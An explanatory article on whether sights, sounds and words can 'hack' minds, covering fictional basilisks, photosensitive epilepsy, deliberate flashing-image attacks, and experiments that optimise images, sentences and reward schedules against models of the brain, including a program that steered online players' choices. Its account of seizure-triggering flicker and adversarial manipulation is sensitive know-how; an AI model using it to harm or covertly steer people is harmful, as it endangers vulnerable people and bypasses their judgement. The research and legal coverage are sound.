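# How far words, sounds and images can change what people believe and do: hypnosis, persuasion and AI

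## What "hacking" a mind would mean, and what fiction has claimed

Influence through the senses means changing people's beliefs, attitudes or actions by what they see, hear or read, rather than with drugs, surgery or physical force. It includes hypnosis, advertising, propaganda, group pressure and plain argument. Psychologists have run experiments on most of these for decades. More recently they have also studied conversations with AI chatbots, which can talk to many people at once and adapt what they write to each one.

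All of this work raises the question of whether something a person sees or hears could make them believe or do something, regardless of what they want. People who fear this often call it "hacking" a mind. The word comes from computing, where an attacker sends a machine data that exploits a flaw in how the machine processes it, so that the machine crashes or runs the attacker's instructions. This works regardless of what the owner wants, and the same data works on every machine with the same flaw. Whether human minds have flaws of that kind is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without a few definitions.

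### Terms and measurements

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that an election was fair. An attitude is how favourably a person regards something, and behaviour is what the person does. The three often conflict. Many smokers, for example, believe that smoking kills and dislike their habit, but still smoke. Because questionnaires are cheap, researchers often use them to measure beliefs and attitudes, and observe behaviour less often.

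Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by offering reasons or appeals that the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation also works without force, but it bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it, as a salesman does by inventing a deadline. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and much ordinary selling is hard to classify. Coercion leaves judgement intact but changes the options, as when a man who understands his situation hands over his wallet at knifepoint. A hack, if one existed, would be an extreme form of manipulation in which the target's judgement played no part in the outcome.

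Suppose researchers give 1,000 people an essay in favour of a new railway and ask them to rate their support from 0 to 100. The average is 55. That doesn't show whether the essay had any effect, because nobody knows how the same people would have answered without it. So the researchers also need a control group that reads something unrelated, and they assign participants to the two groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything but what they read, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the control group averages 50, the essay's effect is 5 percentage points (pp), the gap between the groups on the 0–100 scale.

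An average effect of 5 pp might mean that every reader moved by 5 points, or that one reader in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 5% of readers changed sides, and possibly nobody did. The effect is easier to interpret when the outcome is a yes or a no, such as buying or voting. If 22% of the treated group and 20% of the control group vote, the effect is 2 pp, a net change of two people in every hundred. A newspaper could truthfully call the same result a 10% increase, which sounds five times as large.

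### Inputs that stop the brain

The idea that a sight can kill is ancient. The mythical basilisk killed with a glance, and SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks* entry lists dozens of later variations, including an 1889 Ambrose Bierce tale about a story that kills its readers. Twentieth-century writers added explanations of how this could work.

In *The Ultimate Melody* (1957), the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined a tune that captures the mind by matching its electrical rhythms. Gilbert Lister, a physiologist who records brainwaves, wonders why some tunes stick in the head for days. He decides that a hit tune fits the electrical rhythms already running in the brain. After comparing hundreds of famous melodies with those rhythms, he concludes that every existing tune is a rough approximation to one ideal melody. To find it he builds a machine called Ludwig, which works through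 variation after variation using the laws he has uncovered. One day his assistant returns from lunch to find the laboratory pulsing with a single long phrase and Lister rigid, his eyes open and unseeing. Neither switching Ludwig off nor shock therapy wakes him. He never recovers, though he sometimes twitches as if he were beating time.

Harry Purvis, the pub storyteller who narrates the story, reasons that if a composer working by rule of thumb can write a tune that stays in your mind for days, the perfect tune would repeat for ever and push out every other thought. Tunes do get stuck in people's heads, but a mild effect does not show that someone could strengthen it without limit. Ludwig, the machine that finds the melody by search, guided by a theory of the brain, is the better idea. The melody also doesn't affect everyone. The assistant walks into the room while it is playing and is unharmed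 because he is tone-deaf.

David Langford, another British writer, moved the idea from sound to pictures in "BLIT", which the magazine *Interzone* published in 1988. According to the encyclopedia article *BLIT (short story)*, a terrorist called Robbo stencils walls with an image known as the Parrot, which kills people who see it properly. He wears goggles that break up his vision. Four policemen die looking at his stencil, and Robbo dies in a cell after his brain pieces the pattern together from the distorted fragments he remembers.

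Langford described where this idea came from in a magazine essay, *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* (1999). He had been reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book on logic and minds that presents Gödel's theorem as a Trojan horse inside mathematics, and had also read about the failings of pattern-recognition software. He wrote that the two came together "in a blaze of implausibility". In an *Author Spotlight* interview with Andrew Liptak, he recalled Hofstadter's analogy of a record that nobody can play because its resonances destroy the player.

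The stories get their air of rigour from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules able to express ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that the system cannot prove. In Langford's mock newsgroup document *comp.basilisk FAQ*, the inventor of the images treats the mind as such a system and infers that some thoughts must crash it. But an unprovable statement does not make a formal system crash. A teacher in Langford's sequel, *Different Kinds of Darkness* (2000), also calls on Alan Turing, and tells his class that for any computer there are problems that will stop it dead. Turing actually proved that no single program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. Some programs do run for ever, but an operating system or a user can stop them, and people get hungry or bored and look away. Logic therefore neither guarantees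 that a lethal image exists nor rules one out, and Langford ended his essay hoping that such images are impossible.

Of these stories, the sequel also pays the most attention to differences between people. Schoolchildren find a milder image, the Trembler, and dare each other to stare at it. It sends crowds of adults into convulsions, but the children build up to looking at it for ten or even twenty seconds. A newcomer who is borderline epileptic has a fit at once. When the Parrot appears on the school door, it kills the caretaker, but a boy who has practised on the Trembler survives.

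### Words that give orders

The melody and the Parrot can only destroy. Neal Stephenson, in *Snow Crash* (1992), imagined something more ambitious, a language that people obey.

The novel also contains a destructive image. Hackers in it spend much of their time in the Metaverse, a shared virtual world, where one of them opens a file, sees a bitmap resembling television static, and suffers brain damage. Stuart Moulthrop noted in his review, *Deuteronomy Comix*, that the image works only on skilled programmers, who have absorbed binary code so thoroughly that their brains can take in the static as code. In a passage quoted in Tracy Seneca's *The Power of Language in Snow Crash and Babel 17* (1994), a researcher named Lagos tells the hero, Hiro Protagonist, that learning binary built new pathways in his brain that leave him open to attack, and warns him, "Just don't stare into any bitmaps."

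Lagos's larger theory is that the language of ancient Sumer worked on the brain at its lowest level. Hiro compares it to machine code, the ones and zeroes that a processor carries out directly, while programs in other languages must first be translated. In this theory, temple priests kept a stock of procedures called *me*, for farming, building, war and so on, which the population ran much as a computer runs software. A *nam-shub* was an utterance that could alter the hearer's brain and body. Enki, a god in the myths but a real man according to Lagos, composed one that spread through Sumer and destroyed people's ability to understand Sumerian. Lagos identifies this event with the Tower of Babel, after which languages multiplied and nobody could program people by voice any longer.

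The villain, a media magnate called L. Bob Rife, wants to restore the old condition. In Moulthrop's summary, Rife spreads a biological virus through drugs and prostitution, and the people who catch it speak in tongues and understand a command language that bypasses reason. So even in the novel, words can control modern people only after Rife has infected them.

Lagos's theory is right on one point, that learning physically changes the brain, but it does not follow that a speaker can use those changes to issue orders. The most obvious evidence against the theory is that scholars read Sumerian today without falling under anyone's control. In the theory, this is because Enki's incantation removed people's capacity to be controlled through the language. Stephenson does include a doubt, when the Librarian, a program that relays Lagos's research, admits that modern linguists cannot tell that Sumerian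 was superior to later languages.

Seneca compared the novel with Samuel Delany's *Babel-17* (1966), in which an enemy's language has no word for "I" and its word for the heroine's side translates as "one who has invaded". She learns the language and starts sabotaging her own ship. Its vocabulary supplies the concepts she reasons with, so the control needs no secret channel into the brainstem.

### Three claims that can be tested

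Taken out of their plots, the stories yield three claims about real people.

1. An input can jam the brain. Some pattern of sound or light, at a volume or brightness that is otherwise harmless, can stop a person from thinking or acting. The claim is not absurd on its face, since flickering light sets off seizures in a small minority of people. What needs testing is how much further the effect goes.
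2. Language can install commands beneath judgement. The right words can make a hearer carry out an instruction, or hold a belief, without having decided to. A fair test has to use something the person would refuse if asked plainly, because people do a great deal on request. Hypnosis is the nearest real candidate, although fiction, as SF Encyclopedia's *Hypnosis* entry puts it, makes it "very much more rapid and reliable than any known medical hypnosis".
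3. Such inputs work on nearly everyone and can spread from person to person. These are separate properties. A catchy tune spreads because people hum it, and it controls nobody.

If each affected person passes an input on to two others, ten rounds reach about two thousand new people, but the input dies out if each person passes it on to fewer than one other on average. Inputs that jam the brain spread poorly this way because their victims are in no state to pass anything on. Only Stephenson's virus is spread by its victims. Clarke's melody stops with Lister, and Langford's Parrot needs terrorists with stencils and, in the sequel, a live television broadcast that kills millions.

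### Four questions for every kind of influence

The same four questions apply to a lethal image, a hypnotist's suggestion and a chatbot's argument. What share of people does it affect (reach)? Can it produce a chosen result (specificity)? Does it work on people who do not want it to (resistance)? How long does the change last (duration)?

An influence can score high on one of these questions and low on another. A sudden loud bang makes almost everybody flinch, even people trying not to, but the effect is over in a second and can't make anyone vote for a particular party. A trusted friend's advice can have a specific effect that lasts for years, but it depends on a willing listener. Hacking a mind in the full sense would need high scores on all four questions at once, which even the fictional weapons mostly lack.

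| Fictional input | Reach | Specificity | Resistance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke's melody | Anyone who is not tone-deaf | None; the victim is simply lost | Unknown; Lister went looking for it | Permanent |
| Langford's Parrot | Nearly everyone who sees it | Death only | Kills the unwilling; practice protects | Permanent |
| Stephenson's image | Skilled programmers | Brain damage only | Harms the unwilling | Lasting |
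| Stephenson's command language | All of Sumer; today, infected people | Any instruction | Overrides the will | Until a counter-incantation |

An ordinary advertisement shows how the questions apply to real influence. Suppose a company sends an advertisement for a new coffee to 100,000 randomly chosen households and nothing to another 100,000. Over the next month, 2.4% of the first group and 2.0% of the second buy the coffee. The net reach is 0.4 percentage points, or 400 extra households, one in every 250. That could be worth a lot of money to the company, but the other 249 in every 250 did what they would have done anyway.

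Specificity is fairly good, because the extra households bought the product on the poster, though the company could not choose which households would do so. To judge resistance, the company would have to ask people beforehand how they felt about buying it. If all the extra buyers already drank coffee and had nothing against the brand, the advertisement only reached people who were open to the idea. A rise among households that had said they would never buy it would be far more surprising.

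Finding out how long the effect lasts takes a second measurement. Three months later the figures might be 2.1% and 2.0%, so three quarters of the effect would be gone. The rest may be due less to the advertisement than to the coffee itself, which a few of those households tried and liked.

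## Sights and sounds that disrupt the brain directly

Flashing light gives some people seizures, and neither willpower nor knowing what the light will do protects them. Music can also trigger seizures, though far more rarely. Other kinds of light make healthy people see shapes that are not there, or change how colours look to them long afterwards.

### How flashing light sets off a seizure

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in which large numbers of brain cells fire together. Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures. In photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or bold, regular patterns can trigger them.

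Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, describe two conditions for light to trigger a seizure. The light must excite a large enough group of cells in the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles signals from the eyes, and those cells must fire rhythmically and in step. Regular flashing produces the rhythm. Most brains have mechanisms that stop such activity from building up across a large area, but these may be impaired in photosensitive people. Sitting further from a screen lowers the risk because each part of the visual cortex serves one part of the field of view, so a picture that takes up less of the field of view excites fewer cells.

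Doctors diagnose photosensitivity by flashing a light at a patient while recording the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Estimates of how many people show an abnormal response range from 0.3% to 8%, but many of these people never have a seizure. Jordan and Vanderheiden give the usual figure for photosensitive epilepsy, 1 in 4,000 people. The case report *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* cites a lower estimate of 1 in 10,000, rising to 1 in 4,000 between the ages of 5 and 24, so the usual figure may fit young people better than the whole population. The condition is more common in girls and women, usually begins in adolescence, and persists in most people who have it.

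Tests on people applying to fly aircraft show that few healthy adults react to flashing light. Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings*, cite British tests in which 44 of 13,658 applicants had abnormal brain activity only while the light was flashing, and one had a convulsion. Among 5,893 Danish applicants, there were 128 abnormal recordings and four seizures. Doctors use this kind of light because it provokes a response in susceptible people, so a weak stimulus does not explain the low numbers. Children would react more often.

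Susceptible people have little time to defend themselves. Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that a person takes at least 160 milliseconds to react to something they see, and a screen running at 60 frames a second shows nine frames in that time. Shutting both eyes doesn't reliably help, and Schwartzman and colleagues note that it makes some people more likely to have a seizure. Covering one eye with a hand lowers the risk.

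### The Pokémon broadcast of December 1997

On 16 December 1997 Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which two colours alternated rapidly for about four seconds. The episode sent 685 children to hospital. By one estimate, about 7 million children were watching, so roughly one in 10,000 went to hospital. Not all of them had seizures, and their symptoms ranged from nausea to convulsions.

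Counts of milder symptoms differ. An official report cited by Jordan and Vanderheiden concluded that more than 10% of all viewers had reported symptoms such as headache and dizziness. *A comparison survey of seizures and other symptoms of Pokemon phenomenon* questioned families who visited 14 children's clinics for other reasons in the two months after the broadcast. Of the children who had watched, 6.1% had some symptom and 0.9% had a seizure. That seizure rate is about 36 times the usual estimate for photosensitive epilepsy, but it is based on only ten children. It is probably too high, because their families had volunteered to answer and knew about the scandal.

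Flashing light may not explain most of the illness. Radford and Bartholomew (2001), in *Pokémon contagion*, studied reports of more than 12,000 sick children and argued that doctors had diagnosed photosensitive epilepsy in only a tiny fraction of them. They attributed most cases to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety and expectation spread real symptoms through a group. They argued that a few genuine seizures led to dramatic news reports, which made other children ill.

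The timing of the illness fits that account only loosely. More people sought medical help after the evening news, but news programmes had also shown the clip, so the flashes may have caused some of the later cases. Flicker can also cause discomfort without a seizure. Nobody can now tell how many of the 12,000 fell ill from the light and how many from hearing about it. If Radford and Bartholomew are even roughly right, though, the news reports affected more children than the flashes did.

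The broadcast seems to have done little lasting damage and to have mostly exposed a susceptibility that was already there. Researchers in Nagoya sent questionnaires to the doctors who had treated 103 of the patients. The Associated Press' *New study follows up on ‘Pokemon’ seizures* (2004) reports that the patients had generally not had another seizure unless they already had epilepsy. HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* adds that some developed epilepsy later and would probably have done so without the cartoon.

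### Safety limits and deliberate attacks

Many photosensitive people learn of their condition only from their first seizure, so warnings alone cannot protect them. Regulators have therefore limited what broadcasters may show. Britain wrote its first guidelines after a 1993 noodle advertisement caused seizures in at least three people, and the authorities tightened the rules again after the *Pokémon* episode. Jordan and Vanderheiden compare five sets of guidelines now in use, one British, one Japanese and three from international standards bodies. All five limit how often and how strongly a picture may flash and how much of the screen the flashing may cover, and they treat some colours with extra caution. The simplest rule, from the body that sets standards for the web, bans anything that flashes more than three times a second.

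The limits seem to work well. A model cited by Jordan and Vanderheiden estimated that material meeting the British rules of 2001 would put at risk only 0.1% of the people who would react to the most provocative flicker on a large television. The estimate assumes that the risk factors act independently, which researchers have hardly tested. Between 2005 and 2021 the British regulator Ofcom still found 30 broadcasts that exceeded its limits, and most of the complaints that led to those findings came from viewers. Toys are a newer gap in protection. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged nine and ten, whose seizures were triggered by a popular flashing pen.

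Anyone can now send a flashing image to a particular person. In 2008 malicious users posted flashing animations on the forums of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity, and similar campaigns followed in 2019 and 2020. The best-known individual victim is Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist with epilepsy who had criticised Donald Trump. A stranger sent him a flashing image on Twitter with the message "You deserve a seizure for your posts." Eichenwald said the resulting seizure lasted eight minutes (Fortune, 2017), and prosecutors said the suspect had texted friends, "let's see if he dies".

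American prosecutors had to fit the case into existing law. According to ABA Journal's *Federal prosecutors drop charges against man accused of causing a journalist's seizure*, a judge dismissed the federal cyberstalking charges at the prosecutors' request. Texas pursued an assault charge, and Raw Story's *Trump-loving troll who attacked veteran reporter Kurt Eichenwald will plead guilty* (2019) reported that the man had agreed to plead guilty to a different charge.

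Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, often called Zach's Law, makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to send flashing images electronically with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy. It is named after Zach Eagling, a boy with epilepsy and cerebral palsy. Trolls sent him flashing images when he was eight and doing a sponsored walk for the Epilepsy Society. The sender must know or suspect that a recipient has epilepsy, or be able to foresee that someone with epilepsy will see the images. Showing someone the images on a phone or other device with the same intention is also an offence. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone had a seizure. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the section took effect on 31 January 2024. The Epilepsy Society's *#ZachsLaw* page describes it as the first law of its kind in the world, as far as the charity knows.

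### Is there anything like Clarke's melody?

Music sets off seizures in a few people, a condition called musicogenic epilepsy. The case report *Musicogenic seizures in temporal lobe epilepsy* puts its prevalence at about 1 in 10 million, which would be about 800 people worldwide. Photosensitive epilepsy, at 1 in 4,000, is 2,500 times as common. Some patients with musicogenic epilepsy have a tumour, a scar or an immune disorder affecting the brain, but in most cases doctors find no structural damage.

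The triggers vary between patients. According to the review *The neuroscience of music perception*, some patients react to one particular piece, others to a genre, a composer, an instrument or a certain quality of sound. The seizure can begin seconds or several minutes after the music starts, and for some people thinking about the piece is enough. Brain scans at the onset of a seizure show activity that may reflect emotion and memory. If that reading is right, the music triggers seizures through what it means to the patient, and a composer who wanted to harm strangers would have no common trigger to use.

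Most people get earworms, tunes that stick in their heads. An earworm is usually a short fragment of a song the person knows well and has heard recently. It may come back for days, but people go on working and talking while it plays. Which tune sticks also depends on the listener's own history, so an earworm is more like a recurring memory than something that takes over the mind.

Clarke was closer to the truth in linking music to the brain's rhythms. EEG recordings show that when people listen to music with a steady beat, electrical activity in the hearing regions of the brain rises and falls in time with the beat. It also follows the rhythm of syllables in speech. Neuroscientists disagree about the cause. The brain may have rhythms of its own that synchronize with the beat, or each note may produce its own response, so that evenly spaced notes produce evenly spaced responses.

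The dispute doesn't matter much for Clarke's story, because on either explanation this tracking is part of ordinary hearing. It happens to people at every concert, and they can still decide to leave. Researchers have also tried to use music's effect on brain waves to treat epilepsy, which would be an obvious use for a tune that could control them. *The neuroscience of music perception* reports some favourable results but calls the evidence limited and of low quality.

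### Seeing what is not there

Bright flickering light can make healthy people hallucinate. The Czech physiologist Jan Purkinje described the effect in 1819, after waving his hands between a candle flame and his closed eyes. In the 1960s the artist Brion Gysin popularised the Dreamachine, a home-made device that produces it. *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, a review by Hewitt, Amaya and colleagues (2025), reports that most people who respond see moving colours and geometric patterns. Faces, objects and whole scenes are less common.

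Flickering light doesn't make everyone hallucinate, though researchers often call the effect reliable. In *Flickering Stimuli Do Not Reliably Induce Visual Hallucinations in Parkinson’s Disease*, Zarkali, Lees and Weil (2019) tried two flicker sources on 16 people, 13 of whom had Parkinson's, and only four saw geometric patterns. We can't infer much about healthy people from such a small and unusual sample, but the result does show that even a strong flicker can fail to produce these patterns.

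The person running the light can influence the kind of pattern people tend to report by changing the speed or brightness, but choosing a scene for them is harder. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (Beauté, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 407 written accounts by visitors to a modern Dreamachine, a public installation that toured Britain in 2022. Of these, 315 came from sessions with flashing light and 92 from sessions with the same music but no flashing. The first group described the usual colours and shapes, but also complex images and altered states of consciousness. The visitors had lain down in a calm room, listened to a short guided meditation and then chosen to write about what happened, so the light was not the only influence on the accounts. An earlier laboratory study with questionnaires, discussed in the same paper, found vivid imagery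 but little general change in consciousness.

Flicker can also change someone's brain waves without causing the experience that seems to go with them. Some researchers found that it produced EEG changes like those seen with psychedelic drugs, but Hewitt and colleagues note that flicker at speeds that cause no hallucinations produced similar changes.

The main danger is again a seizure. Schwartzman and colleagues collected reports from four laboratories, which had screened out people with epilepsy. The laboratories recorded no seizures and 20 minor problems, such as anxiety, dizziness and sore eyes. A company whose phone app flashes light at closed eyes reported nine seizures in about 3.8 million sessions. The company counted only cases that users reported, so the true rate could be much higher.

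The McCollough effect is gentler and lasts much longer. A person spends several minutes looking alternately at, for example, red vertical stripes and green horizontal ones. Afterwards, black-and-white vertical stripes look slightly green and horizontal ones slightly pink. A common explanation, set out in the review *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, is that cells tuned to the original combinations of colour and direction become less responsive, so cells tuned to the opposite colour respond more strongly by comparison.

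The tired-cell explanation works best for effects that fade quickly. An ordinary afterimage, such as the spot left by a camera flash, is gone within a minute or so, but the McCollough effect can persist long after viewing ends. *A category contingent aftereffect for faces labelled with different religious affiliation* notes that some visual aftereffects last for months, which suggests something more like learning than tired cells. Its own experiment found an aftereffect that changed how faces looked, depended on the religious label attached to them, and was still there seven days later. The strength of such effects also varies between people. *Synesthesia and the McCollough Effect* (Ramachandran and Marcus, 2017) found a stronger McCollough effect in people who naturally see printed letters in colour.

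### What such inputs can and cannot control

Reach, specificity, resistance and duration come out very differently for these four effects.

| Input | Reach | Specificity | Resistance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light that causes seizures | About 1 in 4,000 people | A seizure and nothing else | Works on the unwilling | Usually minutes, though injuries can last |
| Music that causes seizures | About 1 in 10 million | A seizure, from a trigger personal to the patient | Works on the unwilling | Usually minutes |
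| Strobe hallucinations | Many people, but not all | Colours and shapes; the operator can't choose a scene | Tested on volunteers | Mostly while the light flashes |
| McCollough effect | Most people who look for long enough | A faint tint on certain stripes | Needs minutes of steady looking | Can last for months |

Flashing light comes closest to a computer hack, because the same input affects many people who share a vulnerability, whether they want it to or not. The defense is similar too, since broadcasters screen out dangerous images before they air, much as software filters out malicious input.

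The likeness does not extend to making someone follow an attacker's instructions. The man who sent Eichenwald a flashing image could choose his victim and give him a seizure, but no pattern of flashes would have improved Eichenwald's opinion of Donald Trump. Flicker works on many people because the visual cortex handles edges, colours and timing in much the same way in all of them, and that stage of processing involves nothing as complicated as an opinion. A person's beliefs about an election depend on the meaning of words and on everything else they already think, which differs from one person to the next.

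## Images, sentences and choices optimised against a model of the brain

Neuroscientists now search for powerful inputs much as Clarke's machine Ludwig searched for its melody. They build a computer model that predicts how a brain or a person will respond to an input, then run a program that searches for the input with the strongest predicted response. The resulting input is called an adversarial stimulus, a term from attacks on image-recognition software, where a change that looks like faint noise can make a program label a photograph of an elephant as a clock. Most researchers who use the method on brains want to check whether they understand how some part of the brain works.

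### How the search works

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the method for experiments on animals. Researchers show an animal many ordinary pictures, record how its neurons respond, and train a model to predict those responses. The model is usually an artificial neural network, a program with many numbers that are adjusted using examples until its predictions are good. A second program then searches for the picture that the model predicts will excite the chosen neurons most. The researchers show the animal that picture and measure whether the neurons respond as predicted.

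The search is an optimisation problem:

x⋆ = arg max f(x), over all x in S

Here x is a possible input, such as a picture written as a list of brightness values, and f(x) is the model's predicted response to it, such as the firing rate of one neuron. S is the set of inputs the researchers allow. "Arg max" means the input that gives the highest value, not the value itself, so x⋆ is the picture the search ends with. To quieten a neuron, researchers look for the input that gives the lowest predicted response instead.

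Sometimes the aim is to alter an existing photograph without changing what it plainly shows. S then contains only near copies of the photograph:

|xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε, for every i

The original photograph is p, and i numbers its brightness values, three for each pixel because a screen mixes three colours. Each value lies between 0 and 255 and may change by at most ε (epsilon). If ε is 2, a value of 120 must stay between 118 and 122.

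Even that leaves far too many pictures to try. An image 256 pixels square has 196,608 brightness values, and most of them could take any of five settings. So the program calculates, for all the values at once, whether raising or lowering each one slightly would increase the predicted response. It then changes them all a little accordingly and repeats the process. With sentences, researchers can score a very long list and pick the ones that score highest.

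The test on living subjects is essential because x⋆ is the best input for the model, and the model may be wrong. A search tends to pick inputs whose effects the model overestimates, and extreme inputs are often unlike anything in the training data.

### Driving chosen neurons

The best-known demonstration is *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019). The researchers synthesised images that made targeted sites in monkeys' V4, an area midway along the brain's pathway for recognising objects, fire faster than they naturally do. They also gained considerable independent control over whole groups of V4 neurons, though they described the method as not yet perfect.

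Researchers can also optimise images without a model, by recording from the neurons themselves. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, published in 2026, describes such experiments on monkeys with electrodes implanted in three visual areas. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second. A program scored the image by the firing rate of one chosen neuron, or a small cluster, and used the scores to propose the next batch. This avoids the errors of a model, but it requires surgery and an animal trained to hold its gaze still.

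In people, researchers usually rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* used models of this activity to design pictures for chosen regions, with an image generator that kept the results natural-looking. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used a related method called NeuroGen, which generates 100 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, keeps the categories with the best predicted response and then refines the pictures. People's brain responses did change. However, a region that responds mostly to faces will respond to any photograph of a face, so a strong response there doesn't show that the viewer has lost control of anything.

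Mood would be a more consequential target. Bashivan told Medical Xpress (2019) that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion might one day help to treat disorders such as depression. The team was then extending its work to the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that feeds into the amygdala, which helps to process emotion. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used altered natural images to reach later stages of vision. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) synthesised images to excite models of the amygdala and its parts. A high predicted response from such a model does not show that an image changes how someone feels, and the amygdala does not correspond to any single emotion. Researchers hope to control mood with optimised images but have not yet done so.

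### Sentences that raise or quieten the language network

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to sentences. The language network is a set of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that people use to understand and produce language. Five volunteers read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fed the same sentences to GPT2-XL, an early language model, and fitted a formula to predict the network's average response from the model's internal activity.

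For sentences left out of the fitting, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Because the scans were noisy, even an ideal model could have reached only about 0.56. The researchers then scored about 1.8 million sentences from large text collections and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

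Three new volunteers read these 500 sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the high group raised the response by 85.7% and the low group lowered it by 97.5%. When four more volunteers read the sentences grouped by type, the high group raised the response by only 12.9% and the low group lowered it by 56.6%, so the size of the effect depended heavily on the design. Seven people is a small sample, but the test was demanding because neither these readers nor the selected sentences had been used to build the model.

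Tuckute and colleagues found that the language network's response to a sentence depended largely on how surprising and how well formed the sentence was. Strange, slightly malformed sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" produced a strong response, while plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch" produced little.

This is a real form of control over the brain, but it is nothing like the commands in *Snow Crash*. The researchers could choose how strongly a region responded, but someone who reads the sentence about the couch just thinks about a couch. The team also tried building sentences by starting with a random one and changing it step by step, as one would change the pixels of an image. In two volunteers, sentences built this way to raise the response raised it by 57%, but those built to lower it did not. Tuckute and colleagues suspect that the search had produced strings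 of words that were barely sentences, and they had never trained the model on such input.

### Altered images that tilt a judgement

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) was an early test of whether images designed to fool software also affect people's choices. Participants glimpsed an altered picture and had to choose between two labels, both wrong. They tended to choose the label that the alteration was meant to produce. This effect was statistically reliable when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

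Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered to push neural networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants would be asked which looked more like a cat. If the alterations had no effect on people, they should pick each version half the time. At the smallest alteration (ε = 2), they picked the version pushed towards the category named in the question on 52% of trials. A neural network that had not been used to design the images did so on 85.3%.

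The smallest alteration shifted about two choices in every hundred. Larger alterations had more effect, and the average shift across all sizes was around 4 to 6 percentage points in three experiments. When participants were asked what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors, even at the largest setting in these experiments, an ε of 16. The effect appears when the question leaves people no other basis for an answer, which seldom happens outside a laboratory.

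Earlier work had cast doubt on such agreement between people and machines. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, from 2020, found it weak and variable, and attributed much of what remained to people making educated guesses from features such as colour when they had only a few answers to choose from. With tighter controls, agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues addressed some of these concerns by comparing each alteration with a mirror-image copy of itself, which is equally strong but no longer fits the picture. People still leaned the predicted way, so the effect looks real, though tiny.

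Image changes can have a larger effect on people when a better model guides the search for them. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to withstand ordinary adversarial changes. Changes that still fool such networks tend to involve features that people also notice. Using these networks, the researchers found small changes that strongly disrupted people's judgement of what a picture showed, or moved it to a category the researchers chose. So 52% is a poor estimate of the most that image changes can do. The result also means that a photograph can cross from one category to another with less change than vision scientists had assumed.

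Seeing a dog as a bird is only a mistake about what a picture shows. Veerabadran and colleagues suggested that adversarial changes might make a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat, but left open whether they could make the politician look more trustworthy. They were still concerned, because software can produce such images automatically and a weak effect on each person could be reliable across a population. Campaigns can already choose flattering photographs, though, and voters have much more than the picture to go on.

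### A program that steers choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to steer behaviour directly. In their first game, a player picked the left or the right square on each of 100 turns and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each turn, a program decided which squares held a reward. The program was meant to make the player favour one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the game, so it could not simply put more rewards on the target.

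The experiment followed the same method as the work on images:

1. The researchers took records of 484 people playing an ordinary version of the game, and trained a network to predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. This network served as a simulated player.
2. They trained the steering program against the simulated player by trial and error, giving it credit each time the simulated player chose the target. In terms of the formula, x was now a whole strategy for placing rewards, and f(x) was the predicted number of target choices. The search ran for hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than any volunteer could sit through.
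3. They set the finished program to play against 157 new people recruited online. During each game, the network followed the player's choices and the program used its estimate of the player's current leanings to place the next reward.

People chose the target on 70% of turns on average, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The simulated player had chosen it on 76.4%.

The program influenced players mostly through the timing of rewards. It placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to look there. If the player has a 90% chance of choosing the target on each of the next ten turns, and the program places a reward on the other square each time, the player will find only one of those ten rewards on average. The program also exploited habits. Some players went straight back to the target after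 finding nothing on the other square, so the program put a reward on the other square for the next turn, when they would miss it.

The players were behaving sensibly given what they had seen. The target had given them better rewards, and they could not know that the program was showing them a slanted sample. In the terms used for a hack, their judgement was working normally on bad evidence.

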